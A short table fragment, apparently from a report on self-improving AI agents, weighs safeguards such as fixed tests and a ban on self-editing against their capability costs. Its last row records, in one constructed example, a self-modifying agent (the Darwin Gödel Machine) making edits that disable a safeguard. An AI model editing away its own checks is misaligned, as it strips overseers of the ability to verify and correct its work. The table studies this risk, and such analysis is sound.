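| Fixed tests | A lower plateau | Measured in digital organisms, inferred for AI | Behaviour moving away from what people have examined | Inferred |
| No self-editing | Over a third of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench, when an unchanging agent made all the edits | Measured, with one score per version | Edits that disable a safeguard | Measured in one constructed example |
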